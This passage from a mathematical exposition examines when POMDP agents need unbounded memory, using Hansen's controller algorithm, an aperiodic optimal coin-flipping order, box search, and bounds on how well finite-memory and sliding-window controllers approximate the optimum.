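- Any other candidate becomes a new memory state.

Finally, the algorithm deletes each old memory state that matches no candidate and cannot be reached from a state that does. Hansen proves that if the old controller was not optimal, the new one is at least as good at every belief and better at some.

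The algorithm stops when every candidate duplicates an existing memory state. The Bellman operator has then left the controller's value function unchanged. The operator's only fixed point is the optimal value function W, so the controller is optimal from every starting belief, provided the agent starts in the right memory state.

A controller like this exists exactly when W has finitely many pieces. If the controller exists, W is the maximum of the controller's finitely many lines, so it has finitely many pieces. Conversely, if W has finitely many pieces, applying the Bellman operator to W returns the same pieces, and each piece has an action and, for each observation, a successor piece. Using the pieces as memory states gives the controller.

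The stopping condition can therefore be stricter than an agent needs. In the radio channel that never switches, W has infinitely many pieces, and the algorithm never reaches an exact optimum. But an agent that knows from the start that the channel is free only has to transmit forever, which takes one memory state. For such cases, the algorithm also stops when another round would change no value by more than ε(1 − γ)/γ, which guarantees an ε-optimal controller.

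Hansen tried the algorithm on Sondik's example, in which a company chooses between marketing a luxury and a standard version of a product. The company can see whether consumers buy, but not whether they prefer its brand. The algorithm added one memory state in the first round, changed three in the second, and made no changes in the third.

In *Solving POMDPs by Searching in Policy Space*, Hansen (2013) tests an algorithm on nine problems with about nine hidden states on average. Five had small optimal controllers, which the algorithm found quickly, sometimes cutting its error bound from more than 1 to zero in a single round. For the other four, it built controllers with a few hundred memory states without reaching an optimum. Hansen concludes that a problem's difficulty depends mainly on how large a controller must be to perform well, and less on the number of states, actions and observations.

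The algorithm may fail to stop even when a finite optimal controller exists. Kaelbling and colleagues suggest the tiger problem as a possible example, because both value iteration and Hansen's algorithm take longer to converge on it as the arithmetic becomes more precise. They suspect that both may need some rounding to finish.

A likely reason is that the four extra memory states form loops, in which one state leads to another and back. A new memory state can only point to existing ones, so the algorithm can close a loop only by overwriting a state, and the replacement must be at least as good in both hidden states. Starting from the five-state controller with γ = 0.75, the algorithm first adds a state for beliefs just below the boundary at 0.947. This state is worth 7.03 if the tiger is on the left and −19.01 if it is on the right. In the next round, the corresponding candidate is worth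 6.68 and −12.72. Because the candidate is worse if the tiger is on the left and better if it is on the right, the algorithm adds it as another state instead of replacing the first. It can continue this way, getting closer and closer to the loop without closing it.

### When two actions tie

At the tiger problem's boundary of 0.947, opening the right door and listening are both worth 5.66, so either is optimal. Exact ties like this are a problem for a program that has to find an optimal action. It can compute the values of two actions to any accuracy by planning further ahead. If one action is better, the two estimates will eventually differ by more than their margins of error. If the actions are exactly equal, the estimates will always stay within those margins of each other, so a program that acts only after finding a clear difference will never act.

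Because several policies can tie for optimal, a process requires unlimited memory only if none of its optimal policies has a finite controller. For example, if every reward is 0, every policy is optimal, including policies with no finite description, but a controller with one memory state is optimal too.

One of Sawaki and Ichikawa's theorems fails for the same reason. It includes the claim that a simple policy must be finitely transient if its value function is piecewise linear. In a radio channel where every reward is 0, the threshold policy has value 0 at every belief, so its value function is a single straight line. But the policy's regions still keep splitting forever, so it is not finitely transient.

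An agent that accepts an ε-optimal policy does not have to detect ties. It can compute the value of each action to within δ/2 and take the one with the highest estimate. The true value of that action is at most δ below the best. Even if the agent loses δ at every step, the total discounted loss is at most δ/(1 − γ), so δ = ε(1 − γ) is small enough.

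## An optimal policy that no finite controller can carry out

On the radio channel that never switches, an agent needs unlimited memory because it has to count what it hears. An agent that observes nothing can also need unlimited memory. A deterministic policy for a blind process is a single infinite list of actions, and in some very small processes the best list never settles into a repeating pattern.

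The example grew out of a voting problem studied in *An Exact Algorithm for the Unanimous Vote Problem* (Duman Keles, Hellerstein and colleagues, 2025). Each voter is a biased coin with a known probability of heads, and the task is to order the coin flips so as to find out as soon as possible whether the vote is unanimous. Flipping stops once both a head and a tail have appeared, or when the coins run out. The order must be fixed in advance and each coin is flipped only once, so the answer is a finite list. The best list follows a simple greedy rule everywhere except possibly at one position near the end.

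In *On Extensions of the Unanimous Vote Problem*, Brody, Diwan and colleagues (2026) let the agent flip each coin any number of times. The list of flips then has no end, so the exceptional position disappears and the greedy rule is optimal at every step. For most pairs of coins, the resulting order never repeats.

### Two coins and four hidden states

Coin 1 lands heads with probability p₁ = 1/4 and coin 2 with probability p₂ = 4/5. The agent must choose an infinite sequence of coins to flip that minimises the expected number of flips needed to see both heads and tails.

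Two coins are enough for the general problem. The expected number of flips is linear in the heads probability used at any one position, so a coin of intermediate bias is never better than both extreme ones. If all the coins favour the same face, the agent should keep flipping the one closest to fair, which takes one memory state. The hard case is p₁ < 1/2 < p₂, where the two coins favour opposite faces.

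As a blind process, the problem has four hidden states. Each flip made before both faces have appeared has a reward of −1.

| Hidden state | After coin 1 | After coin 2 | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | all heads 1/4, all tails 3/4 | all heads 4/5, all tails 1/5 | −1 |
| all heads | all heads 1/4, done 3/4 | all heads 4/5, done 1/5 | −1 |
| all tails | all tails 3/4, done 1/4 | all tails 1/5, done 4/5 | −1 |
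| done | done | done | 0 |

In practice someone would tell the agent when to stop. That would not help it choose a coin, because the choice makes no difference once the process ends. While the flipping continues, the agent knows only that all the flips so far have shown the same face.

Let Hₖ be the probability that the first k flips all land heads, and Tₖ the probability that they all land tails. Each is a product with one factor per flip. Flip k + 1 takes place exactly when the first k flips agree, so the expected number of flips is

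1 + Σ (Hₖ + Tₖ),

summed over k from 1 upwards. The order in which the agent used the coins does not affect Hₖ and Tₖ, only how often it used each one.

### The greedy rule and the swap

The rule is to flip coin 1 when the past flips are more likely to have been all heads, and coin 2 when they are more likely to have been all tails. The agent thus picks the coin with the better chance of producing the missing face. If the two pasts are equally likely, as before the first flip, either coin will do.

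To see why, take an order that breaks the rule. Suppose Tₖ > Hₖ, so the agent should flip coin 2 next, but the order has coin 1 there and goes on using it for j flips in all before coin 2 appears. Exchange the first of those coin 1 flips with the coin 2 flip that follows them. Nothing changes up to flip k. From flip k + j + 1 onwards nothing changes either, because both orders have by then used each coin equally often. In between, after k + i flips with i from 1 to j, the original order gives

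Hₖ p₁ⁱ and Tₖ (1 − p₁)ⁱ,

while the new one gives

Hₖ p₂ p₁ⁱ⁻¹ and Tₖ (1 − p₂)(1 − p₁)ⁱ⁻¹.

Subtracting the new total from the old leaves

(p₂ − p₁) [Tₖ (1 − p₁)ⁱ⁻¹ − Hₖ p₁ⁱ⁻¹].

This is positive because Tₖ > Hₖ and 1 − p₁ > p₁, so the swap lowers the expected number of flips. If coin 2 never appears again, no swap is possible, but replacing the single offending flip with a flip of coin 2 gives the same expression for every i, without an upper limit. The case Hₖ > Tₖ is symmetric.

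For example, suppose the agent alternates coins, starting with coin 2. After two flips, the probability of all heads is 0.20 and of all tails 0.15, so the rule selects coin 1, but the alternating order uses coin 2. Swapping the third and fourth flips lowers the chance of needing a fourth flip from 0.19 to 0.1625 and changes nothing else, so it saves 0.0275 flips on average.

Brody and colleagues add up the differences between the two orders and use only the fact that the sum is positive. The next step goes beyond their paper. Each difference is positive, so the swap never makes the flipping more likely to continue at any point. We can repair any order by fixing its first departure from the rule, then the next, and so on. Each repair leaves the earlier flips alone, so the first n flips are final after at most n repairs. No repair raises Hₙ + Tₙ, so an order that follows the rule has the smallest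 possible Hₙ + Tₙ for every n.

This also fills a gap in the published proof, which shows that any order breaking the rule can be improved but assumes that a best order exists. An order that breaks the rule at an unbalanced position is strictly worse than the rule, because it can be improved by a definite amount and no order beats the rule.

When all heads and all tails are equally likely, the choice of coin doesn't matter. Either coin halves the chance that the flipping continues. After coin 2, all heads is more likely, so the rule selects coin 1. After coin 1, all tails is more likely, so the rule selects coin 2. Both orders lead to the same position after two flips.

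### The order and its cost

Following the rule from the start, with coin 2 first, gives these probabilities.

| Flips so far | All heads | All tails | Next coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.15 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.1125 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.04 | 0.0225 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.0169 | 2 |
| 6 | 0.008 | 0.0034 | 1 |
| 7 | 0.002 | 0.0025 | 2 |
| 8 | 0.0016 | 0.0005 | 1 |
| 9 | 0.00040 | 0.00038 | 1 |

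The first fifteen flips are 2, 1, 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 2. The expected number of flips is 2.6213, which is the sum of the two probability columns, the later terms, and the 1 for the first flip.

The table below compares other ways of choosing the coins. In the last column, flip k + 1 counts as γᵏ instead of 1, with γ = 0.9.

| Policy | Expected flips | Discounted cost |
|---|---|---|
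| Always coin 2 | 5.25 | 3.791 |
| Always coin 1 | 4.333 | 3.367 |
| Choose at random, coin 1 with probability 6/11 | 3 | 2.636 |
| Alternate, starting with coin 2 | 2.66176 | 2.39570 |
| Alternate, starting with coin 1 | 2.62132 | 2.36847 |
| Greedy rule | 2.62129 | 2.36846 |
| Choose after seeing each face | 2.271 | 2.113 |

The random policy is the best memoryless one. With those odds, every flip is effectively fair, and the second face takes two more flips to appear on average.

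Alternation does almost perfectly if it starts with coin 1. It can start that way because the first position is balanced, and the greedy order then begins 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 1. This matches plain alternation for nine flips. At the tenth, all heads is ahead, 0.00040 to 0.00038, so the agent should flip coin 1 again. Fewer than one try in a thousand reaches the tenth flip, so the mistake makes alternation only slightly worse than optimal.

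### Why the order never repeats

Brody and colleagues prove exactly when the optimal order is periodic. Let

h = p₂/(1 − p₂) and t = (1 − p₁)/p₁.

A flip of coin 2 multiplies the ratio of Hₖ to Tₖ by h, and a flip of coin 1 divides it by t. By the theorem, the order is periodic if log_h t is rational, and otherwise is not even eventually periodic. Here h = 4 and t = 3, and log₄3, about 0.7925, is irrational. If it were a fraction b/a, then 3ᵃ would equal 4ᵇ, but 3ᵃ is odd and 4ᵇ is even.

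A proof shorter than theirs keeps a running score. Write α for log_h t, and let N₁ and N₂ be the number of times the agent has flipped each coin so far. The score is

x = αN₁ − N₂.

All heads is the more likely past exactly when h raised to the power N₂ is greater than t raised to the power N₁, that is, when x is negative. So if x is negative, the agent flips coin 1 and adds α; otherwise it flips coin 2 and subtracts 1. The score starts at 0. It never falls below −1, because the agent subtracts only from a score of at least 0, and it stays below α, because the agent adds only to a negative score.

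Suppose the order eventually repeated a block containing a flips of coin 1 and b flips of coin 2. Each repetition would change the score by aα − b. This change would have to be zero, because the score always stays between −1 and α. That would make α equal to b/a, a rational number. But α = log₄3 is irrational, so the order never becomes periodic.

Conversely, let α = b/a in lowest terms. Every score is then a multiple of 1/a between −1 and α. There are finitely many such scores, and each determines the next, so the scores must eventually cycle. Two different scores never lead to the same next score, since subtracting 1 always gives a score below α − 1 and adding α always gives a score of at least α − 1. The cycle must therefore include the starting score of 0, so the order repeats from the first flip in blocks of a + b.

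For example, if p₁ were 1/3 instead of 1/4, t would be 2 and α would be ½. The score would run 0, −1, −½, 0, and the agent would repeat 2, 1, 1 forever. If p₁ were 1/5, the coins would be mirror images of each other, and alternating between them would be optimal.

The published proof connects the order to a known family of sequences called mechanical words. A mechanical word with slope α between 0 and 1 is the list of 0s and 1s given by

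⌊α(m + 1)⌋ − ⌊αm⌋ for m = 0, 1, 2, …,

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. It records when a line of slope α climbs past a whole number, and mathematicians have long known that it is periodic exactly when the slope is rational. Brody and colleagues assume that h is greater than t, which they can do by symmetry. Coin 2 then never comes up twice in a row, and the whole order is fixed by the lengths of the runs of coin 1. Each run is one longer than the matching run of 0s in the mechanical word.

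For these coins, the length of the run after the kth flip of coin 2 is the number of powers of 3 that are at least 4ᵏ⁻¹ and less than 4ᵏ. There are two from 1 up to 4 (1 and 3), one from 4 up to 16 (9), one from 16 up to 64 (27), and two from 64 up to 256 (81 and 243), so the run lengths begin 2, 1, 1, 2. Brody and colleagues first found this kind of pattern with coins of 1/3 and 3/4, where it counts powers of 2 between powers of 3. They report that Google's Gemini model suggested the link to mechanical words.

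The optimal order is usually aperiodic, because log_h t is irrational with probability 1 when p₁ and p₂ are drawn at random from either side of ½. Periodic cases lie arbitrarily close to any given pair, but their periods can be very long. With p₂ = 4/5 and p₁ ≈ 0.2500074, α is 42/53, and the optimal order repeats only after 95 flips. So even in the periodic cases, an optimal controller may need to be arbitrarily large, although the process always has four hidden states and two actions.

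### No finite controller is optimal

Brody and colleagues do not discuss controllers, but the conclusion follows quickly from their theorem. A deterministic controller that always gets the same observation, like the controllers that could not hit an exact total, ends up repeating one block of actions forever, so the order it produces is eventually periodic.

For p₁ = 1/4 and p₂ = 4/5, only two orders are optimal. A position is balanced only if 4^N₂ = 3^N₁, which happens only before the first flip. The agent can therefore start with either coin, but that choice determines every later flip. The two orders are identical from the third flip on, and neither is eventually periodic, so no deterministic finite-state controller can produce either.

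As on the radio channel, randomising does not help, because an optimal randomised controller could be turned into an optimal deterministic one.

Discounting changes none of this. With a discount factor γ, the expected cost is

1 + Σ γᵏ(Hₖ + Tₖ).

The greedy order makes every Hₖ + Tₖ as small as possible, so it minimises this sum whatever the weights γᵏ are. Departing from it at an unbalanced position still makes at least one term larger than necessary, and that term has positive weight when γ is above 0. The greedy order is therefore optimal for every discount factor, as well as for every finite number of flips. It also remains optimal if flips have no cost and the agent instead receives a reward of 1 on finishing. If finishing takes N flips, their discounted cost is (1 − γᴺ)/(1 − γ), so minimising its expected value means maximising the expected value of γᴺ.

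There is a discounted process for which no finite controller is optimal, even though it has only four hidden states, two actions and one observation, and all its probabilities are simple fractions. Its optimal value function must have infinitely many pieces, because finitely many would yield an optimal finite controller.

The agent needs the endless order only if it starts without knowing how the first flip landed. If it knows the flip landed heads, it should use coin 1 forever, and if it knows the flip landed tails, it should use coin 2 forever. One memory state is enough in either case.

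### What seeing the faces would change

If the agent sees each face, the process is fully observable and its best policy is a table with one coin per state.

| State | Best coin | Expected flips still needed |
|---|---|---|
| start | 1 | 2.271 |
| all heads | 1 | 1.333 |
| all tails | 2 | 1.25 |

From the all-heads state, coin 1 shows tails three times in four, so the agent needs 4/3 more flips on average. From the all-tails state, it needs 5/4 more with coin 2. The first coin matters because it affects which of these states the agent reaches. Starting with coin 1 takes 1 + ¼ × 4/3 + ¾ × 5/4 = 2.271 flips on average, and starting with coin 2 takes 2.317. When the faces are hidden, both starts are equally good.

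The agent needs 0.35 more flips here, or about 15%, because it does not see the faces. Brody and colleagues prove that for any set of coins the increase is at most half a flip and at most 20%. Both limits are reached when coin 1 always lands tails and coin 2 is fair. The agent then needs 2.5 flips if it sees the faces and 3 if it does not. The proof of the 20% limit relabels heads and tails if necessary and then compares three orders: always coin 2, coin 1 once and then always coin 2, and alternation starting with coin 2. At least one of these always stays within the limit. Each needs at most two memory states, so there is always a controller of that size that needs at most 20% more flips than an agent that sees the faces.

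The optimal policy for the hidden version is still short to state: flip coin 1 if all heads is the more likely past, and coin 2 otherwise. In Sawaki and Ichikawa's terms, it is a simple policy, with two regions of beliefs and a flat boundary between them. But the regions keep splitting forever because the score takes a new value at every step, and no finite set of memory states can track it.

A program can carry out the policy with two counters, N₁ and N₂. It compares αN₁ with N₂, computing more decimal places of α when the two are close. This always settles the comparison except at the start, when the two are equal and either coin is fine. After a million flips the agent has used coin 1 about 558,000 times and coin 2 about 442,000 times, so each counter fits in 20 bits. The number of bits needed grows very slowly, but without limit.

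### Searching boxes

Operations researchers met the same behaviour in the 1960s. An object is hidden in one of several boxes, and a look into the right box misses it with a known probability. Black (1965), in *Discrete Sequential Search*, gives a short proof of the best order of looks. The nth look into box i finds the object with probability

pᵢ(1 − mᵢ)mᵢⁿ⁻¹,

where pᵢ is the prior probability of the box and mᵢ its miss probability. Every plan with a finite expected cost has to look into every box infinitely often, so all such plans contain the same looks, and only their order differs. The best plan divides each look's probability of success by its cost and takes the looks from the highest ratio to the lowest. This never calls for a third look into a box before the second, because the ratios for each box fall from one look to the next.

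This too is a blind process, since the searcher learns from a failed look only that the search goes on. Take two boxes that are equally likely to hold the object, with looks of equal cost and miss probabilities of 1/2 for box A and 1/3 for box B. Successive looks into A succeed with probabilities 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, and those into B with 1/3, 1/9, 1/27 and so on. The searcher should therefore visit the boxes in the order in which powers of 2 (from 4 up) and powers of 3 (from 3 up) appear on the number line: 3, 4, 8, 9, 16, 27, 32, 64, 81, which gives B, A, A, B, A, B, A, A, B. This order never settles into a repeating block, because a block with a looks into A and b into B would require 2ᵃ = 3ᵇ, which is impossible. The first n looks are always the n most likely to succeed, so this order, like the greedy order of flips, gives the best chance of finishing within n steps for every n,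 and it remains optimal with discounting.

Black notes that the best plan is eventually periodic if the logarithms of the miss probabilities are commensurable, that is, whole-number multiples of a common quantity. Lidbetter (2025) adds in *A Review of Minimum Cost Box Searching Games* that the best searches cannot be cyclical otherwise. In one of his examples, a look misses with probability 1/2 in one box and 1/16 in the other. Four misses in the first box are as informative as one in the second, and the best searches repeat every five looks. He does not consider the condition very restrictive, since probabilities that satisfy it can approximate any miss probabilities as closely as one likes, though the whole numbers involved may have to be very large.

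### When to take a measurement

Aperiodic schedules also arise when an agent decides how often to measure something precisely. In *Optimal Policies for Observing Time Series and Related Restless Bandit Problems*, Dance and Silander (2017) study a quantity that drifts at random, such as the number of occupied parking spaces in a street. At each step the agent chooses between a poor measurement and a precise one with a larger penalty, and it also incurs a penalty for its uncertainty. The hidden quantity can be any real number, so the process has infinitely many states.

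The agent's uncertainty is the variance of its belief. Under the model's normal distributions, this variance depends on which measurements the agent took and not on what they showed, so the agent can write down its whole measurement schedule in advance. Dance and Silander prove that, under discounting, the best policy is to take the precise measurement whenever the variance reaches a fixed threshold.

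In one of their examples, the variance rises by 1 at every step without a measurement, and a precise measurement turns a variance v into 1/(0.1 + 1/(v + 1)). The agent measures whenever the variance is at least 5. Starting at 5, it measures, and the variance falls to 3.75. The variance then rises to 4.75 and 5.75, a second measurement lowers it to 4.03, and after it rises to 5.03 the agent measures again. The agent repeats a five-step cycle in which it measures, skips two steps, measures again and skips one.

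Dance (2023), in *Optimal policies and restless bandits for making costly observations*, describes how the schedule changes with the threshold. As the threshold rises, the share of steps with a precise measurement falls from 1 through 2/3, 1/2 and 2/5 to 0. If the agent's variance starts at the threshold, every share between 0 and 1 occurs for some threshold. The schedule is periodic if the share is rational and aperiodic if it is irrational. The aperiodic schedules are called Sturmian words, which are the irrational case of mechanical words.

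Periodic and aperiodic schedules are distributed differently here than with the coins. Each periodic schedule belongs to a whole interval of thresholds and each aperiodic one to a single threshold, so a slight change in the threshold usually leaves a periodic schedule the same but always alters an aperiodic one. The difference arises because a precise measurement brings any two variances closer together, which reduces the effect of the past. With the coins, if −1 is joined to α to form a circle, each flip moves the score around it by the same distance, so two scores always stay the same distance apart.

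## How close a finite controller comes under discounting

No finite controller can produce the best order for the two coins, but alternating them, starting with coin 1, raises the discounted cost by only about 0.00001. Under discounting, for every finite process and every ε above 0, some finite-state controller is ε-optimal. The size of the controller needed varies enormously from one process to another.

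### Ignoring the distant future

Let every reward lie between r_min and r_max. Discounted back to the start, the rewards from step T onwards add up to at least γᵀr_min/(1 − γ) and at most γᵀr_max/(1 − γ). Suppose the agent follows a plan that is optimal for the first T steps and then does anything at all. If V_T is the best value achievable over those steps, the agent gets at least V_T + γᵀr_min/(1 − γ), and no policy gets more than V_T + γᵀr_max/(1 − γ). The agent therefore loses at most

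γᵀ(r_max − r_min)/(1 − γ),

which shrinks to zero as T grows. A plan for T steps is a finite table, so a controller can carry it out with one memory state per decision point and then repeat its last action forever. Simão, Suilen and Jansen (2023), in *Safe Policy Improvement for POMDPs via Finite-State Controllers*, credit Bonet with the general result that controllers come arbitrarily close to the optimum as their memory grows.

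Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, so no value exceeds 1/(1 − γ), and let ε be 1% of that maximum. Then γᵀ must be at most 0.01, which gives T = 90 for γ = 0.95. With two possible observations, the plan has 2⁹⁰ − 1 decision points, because the naive controller treats every sequence of up to 89 observations as a different history.

| Discount factor | Steps to plan for | Histories to distinguish |
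|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 44 | 1.8 × 10¹³ |
| 0.95 | 90 | 1.2 × 10²⁷ |
| 0.99 | 459 | 1.5 × 10¹³⁸ |

The controller with γ = 0.95 needs only 90 bits while it runs to record which sequence it has received, but its table of actions is too large for any machine to store. Halving the permitted loss adds 13.5 steps to the plan and makes the table nearly 12,000 times larger.

These numbers can be far higher than a process requires. The tiger problem, for example, has an exactly optimal controller with five memory states for an agent that starts undecided. The bound depends on the process only through its rewards and its number of observations, so it is the same for the tiger problem as for a much harder problem that matches it in both.

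The guarantee is also weaker than "within 1%" suggests, because the 1% is relative to the largest conceivable value. Suppose the junction in the corridor with a sign is 100 steps away and γ = 0.95. Turning correctly is then worth 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.006, while ε is 0.2. An agent that ignores the sign is therefore still ε-optimal, even though it loses half the value it could have earned.

### When a few recent observations are enough

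A controller can use less memory by storing only the last k actions and observations. It computes a belief from them as if the belief k steps ago had been some fixed starting belief. The loss in value depends on how far the computed belief is from the true one.

Let Q(b, a) be the value of taking action a at belief b and acting optimally afterwards, so that W(b) is the largest Q(b, a). For any policy π,

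V* − V(π) = E[Σ γᵗ(W(bₜ) − Q(bₜ, aₜ))],

summed over all steps t. The term for step t is W(bₜ) minus the expected reward at that step and minus γ times the expected value of W(bₜ₊₁), so when we add up the terms, all the W's except the first cancel. A policy's total loss is thus the discounted sum of what its individual actions give away.

The distance d between two beliefs is the amount of probability that would have to move to turn one into the other. With two hidden states, this is the difference between the probabilities the two beliefs give to either state. The value of a conditional plan at belief b is Σ b(s)α(s), where the α(s) all lie within a range of width D = (r_max − r_min)/(1 − γ), so its value differs by at most dD between the two beliefs. An agent that chooses the best action for the wrong belief can overrate that action by dD and underrate the truly best one by dD, so it loses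 at most 2dD. If the expected distance is never more than d, the total loss is at most 2dD/(1 − γ).

The radio channel that swaps with probability 0.1 shows how fast d can shrink. When two agents with different beliefs hear the same reading, it multiplies both agents' odds that the channel is free by 4 or divides both by 4, so the gap between their log odds stays the same. The prediction step, which allows for a swap, then shrinks that gap by at least 20%. So k readings after resetting its belief to ½, an agent is within about 0.83 × 0.8ᵏ of the true belief, whatever the readings were.

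With γ = 0.95, transmitting on a channel that is always free is worth 20, so we set ε to 0.2, which is 1% of that. The truncation bound guarantees a loss of at most ε with a plan of 112 steps, and the bound 2dD/(1 − γ) guarantees it with a window of 42 readings, but three readings are enough. The table gives the average reward per step once the window is full.

| Readings remembered | Possible windows | Reward per step | Share of the best |
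|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.200 | 73.6% |
| 2 | 4 | 0.244 | 89.8% |
| 3 | 8 | 0.265 | 97.6% |
| 4 | 16 | 0.269 | 98.9% |
| 5 | 32 | 0.271 | 99.8% |
| all | unlimited | 0.2716 | 100% |

The window works so well because older readings rarely matter. If the latest reading is "busy", the agent should wait, whatever it heard before. If the last two are both "free", it should transmit. The decision depends on earlier readings only when a "free" follows a "busy", and then one or two more are usually enough. No finite controller is optimal from every starting belief here, but the cases that require a long memory are rare, and in those cases the agent is almost indifferent between its actions.

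An agent can forget old readings and lose little even if the hidden state never changes. On the radio channel that never switches, the optimal agent must count readings without limit. But 15 readings identify the channel's state almost perfectly, so an agent that transmits when most of the last 15 were "free" is wrong 0.4% of the time. In the long run it loses 0.0064 per step out of a possible 0.5.

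A window still uses more memory than necessary. The 15 readings can form 32,768 different windows. A controller that keeps a running count of "free" minus "busy" readings, limited to the range −4 to 4, has nine memory states and loses only 0.0029 per step.

Kutay, Eryilmaz and Shroff (2026), in *Finite-Memory Control of POMDPs*, prove that a counter can outperform every window that uses the same amount of memory. In their example, the agent receives a noisy bit at each step and must guess a hidden label, 0 or 1. The process redraws the label at random intervals of at most 2ᴮ − 1 steps, and the agent sees how old the current label is. A controller with 2ᴮ memory states can act optimally by counting the 1s since the last redraw. With B = 3, the bits 0000001 and 1110001 agree in their last four places, so an agent that keeps three past bits and the current one can't tell them apart. But the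 best guess is 0 after the first sequence, which has one 1, and 1 after the second, which has four. The paper shows that the window does worse than the counter for every discount factor.

### What makes an agent's belief forget its past

Control theorists call the belief update a filter. A filter is stable if two agents with different starting beliefs come to agree when they receive the same observations. McDonald and Yüksel (2019) point out in *Exponential Filter Stability via Dobrushin's Coefficient* that eventual agreement is not enough for many purposes. To choose a window length, a designer needs to know how fast the beliefs merge.

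One sufficient condition is that every observation is informative. Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022), in *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time*, require a constant ω above 0 such that for any two beliefs b and b′, the probabilities that they give to the next observation satisfy

Σ |P(o | b) − P(o | b′)| ≥ ω Σ |b(s) − b′(s)|,

with one sum over observations and the other over states. (They write γ for ω, which would clash with the discount factor.) The radio sensor has ω = 0.6. A sensor that reports the true state half the time and a random state otherwise has ω = ½, and a blind process has ω = 0. The condition says nothing about transitions, so it holds whether the channel swaps or not. Golowich and colleagues consider this an advantage, since an engineer can often install a better sensor but can't change how the system moves.

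Under this condition, the expected distance Σ |b(s) − b′(s)| between the true belief and a belief restarted from equal probabilities t steps ago is at most (1 − ω⁴)ᵗ|S|, whatever policy the agent follows. For the radio sensor, this bound falls below 0.01 after 39 steps.

The word "expected" matters because a single observation can drive two beliefs further apart. Suppose one agent believes the swapping channel is free with probability 0.036 and another believes it is free with probability 0.100. After a "free" reading, which surprises both, their beliefs are 0.371 and 0.468, so the gap has grown by about half.

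Golowich and colleagues first measure the gap between the two agents' beliefs by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how poorly one distribution stands in for another. The transition step can't increase this divergence. An observation lowers its average by the divergence between the two agents' predictions of that observation, and ω guarantees that this drop is not too small. But the drop may be proportional only to the square of the current divergence. In that case the divergence falls roughly as 1/t, and an agent that must keep its error small over a long horizon would need a window longer than the horizon. They get the exponential rate from a finer argument about how much the divergence varies around its average after an observation.

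Their planning algorithm works backwards from the last step, as for a fully observable process, but uses windows in place of states. For a horizon of H steps, it finds an ε-optimal policy in time

H(|O||A|)^w, with w = C log(|S|H/ε)/ω⁴,

where C is a fixed constant. Working through all histories would take time of order (|O||A|)ᴴ. With the window, doubling the horizon adds a fixed number of steps to w, while with full histories it doubles the exponent. A second version of the theorem has log²(|S|H/ε)/ω² in place of log(|S|H/ε)/ω⁴, which is better when observations are poor and the accuracy is moderate. The model has a finite horizon, but its rewards may differ from step to step, so a discounted problem cut off at step T fits it. *Learning in Observable POMDPs, without Computationally Intractable Oracles* (2022) extends the forgetting result to many other restarting beliefs and uses it for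 an agent that has to learn the model as well.

Only near-optimal policies can rely on a short history in this way. Golowich and colleagues note that the exactly optimal policy may still depend on the whole history, as it does for the radio channel that never switches. The condition is also demanding, because it requires at least as many observations as states.

Even if every two states have different observation probabilities, a reading may not bring two agents' beliefs closer together. Suppose a sensor reports 1 with probability 0, ½ and 1 in three states, respectively. An agent sure of the middle state and an agent that gives each outer state probability ½ both expect a 1 with probability ½, so the next reading can't bring their beliefs together.

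Golowich and colleagues also proved, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, that no algorithm can do much better than theirs and that planning takes close to exponential time if observations only separate pairs of states. Under this hypothesis, the logic problem 3-SAT can't be solved in less than exponential time. An OpenAI model refuted the hypothesis in October 2026 with a computer-checked proof, and Lance Fortnow (October 2026) recounts in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Both lower bounds have therefore lost this support, but the refutation doesn't supply a faster planning algorithm.

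Beliefs can also forget because the process itself does. Kara and Yüksel (2020), in *Near Optimality of Finite Memory Feedback Policies*, measure this by the overlap between rows of a probability table. To find it, take two rows, add up the smaller of the two entries in each column, and keep the lowest total over all pairs of rows. If the overlap is 1, the next state has the same distribution wherever the process is now, and if it is 0, some pair of states never lead to the same place. Let δ_T be the overlap of the transition table for the worst action and δ_O the overlap of the observation table. McDonald and Yüksel had proved that the expected gap between two beliefs shrinks at every step by the factor

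α = (1 − δ_T)(2 − δ_O)

or more, provided the agent never rules out a state that is possible. If α is below 1 and the discount factor is small enough, Kara and Yüksel show that a window of N steps loses at most Kαᴺγᴺ, where K does not depend on N. The agent has to store an action for each of |O|ᴺ⁺¹|A|ᴺ windows. With two actions and two observations, that is 2,048 for N = 5 and about two million for N = 10.

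For the machine whose operator gets an inspection report every period, δ_T is 1/3 and δ_O is 1/2, so α is exactly 1 and the theorem just fails to apply. If the inspection were wrong 30% of the time instead of 25%, α would be 0.93 and the theorem could apply. A worse sensor makes the condition easier to meet, the reverse of what Golowich and colleagues require, because the factor 2 − δ_O allows for observations that drive beliefs apart, which an uninformative observation can't do.

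Kara and Yüksel consider a model where a position moves to a point between −t and t, plus Gaussian noise, and the sensor reports only a sign. If the movement noise has a standard deviation of 1.5t, any sensor meets their condition. At 1.0t, the sensor noise must be at least 1.65 times the largest signal, and at 0.5t, at least 20 times the largest signal.

The discount factor must satisfy an even more restrictive condition, γ < 1/(4c + 1), where c measures how strongly a change in the current belief can change the distribution of the next one. Even with c = 1, this allows only discount factors below 0.2. Kara and Yüksel give a second theorem that can reach discount factors near 1 if the process mixes strongly, but it requires a bound on the belief error for every possible sequence of observations, not just on average.

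Both theorems give only sufficient conditions. The swapping radio channel has α = 1.28, but its beliefs merge quickly and a window of three readings works well. Kara and Yüksel also report cases where α is not below 1 and the error from a finite window still goes to zero.

### What too little memory must cost

In the corridor with a sign, a window of any length can fail, while one bit of the right information is enough. Kutay and colleagues ask how much any controller with B bits of memory must lose, whatever it stores. Their controllers have at most 2ᴮ memory states, also see the current observation, and may change their rules over time.

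Kutay and colleagues start from the formula for the total loss as a sum over actions. At a chosen step t, they look for situations in which the agent must know something about the past. To do this, they divide some of the possible beliefs into N groups so that, for any given current observation, each group has a different best action and any other action loses at least η. They call such a division a decision witness. They leave out beliefs for which several actions are nearly equally good, since confusing those beliefs adds little loss.

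To choose correctly, the agent has to identify the group from its memory and the current observation. Fano's inequality, a standard result of information theory, gives a lower limit on how often it must get this wrong. If the N groups are equally likely and the current observation carries no information about them, the agent errs with probability at least

1 − (B + 1)/log₂N.

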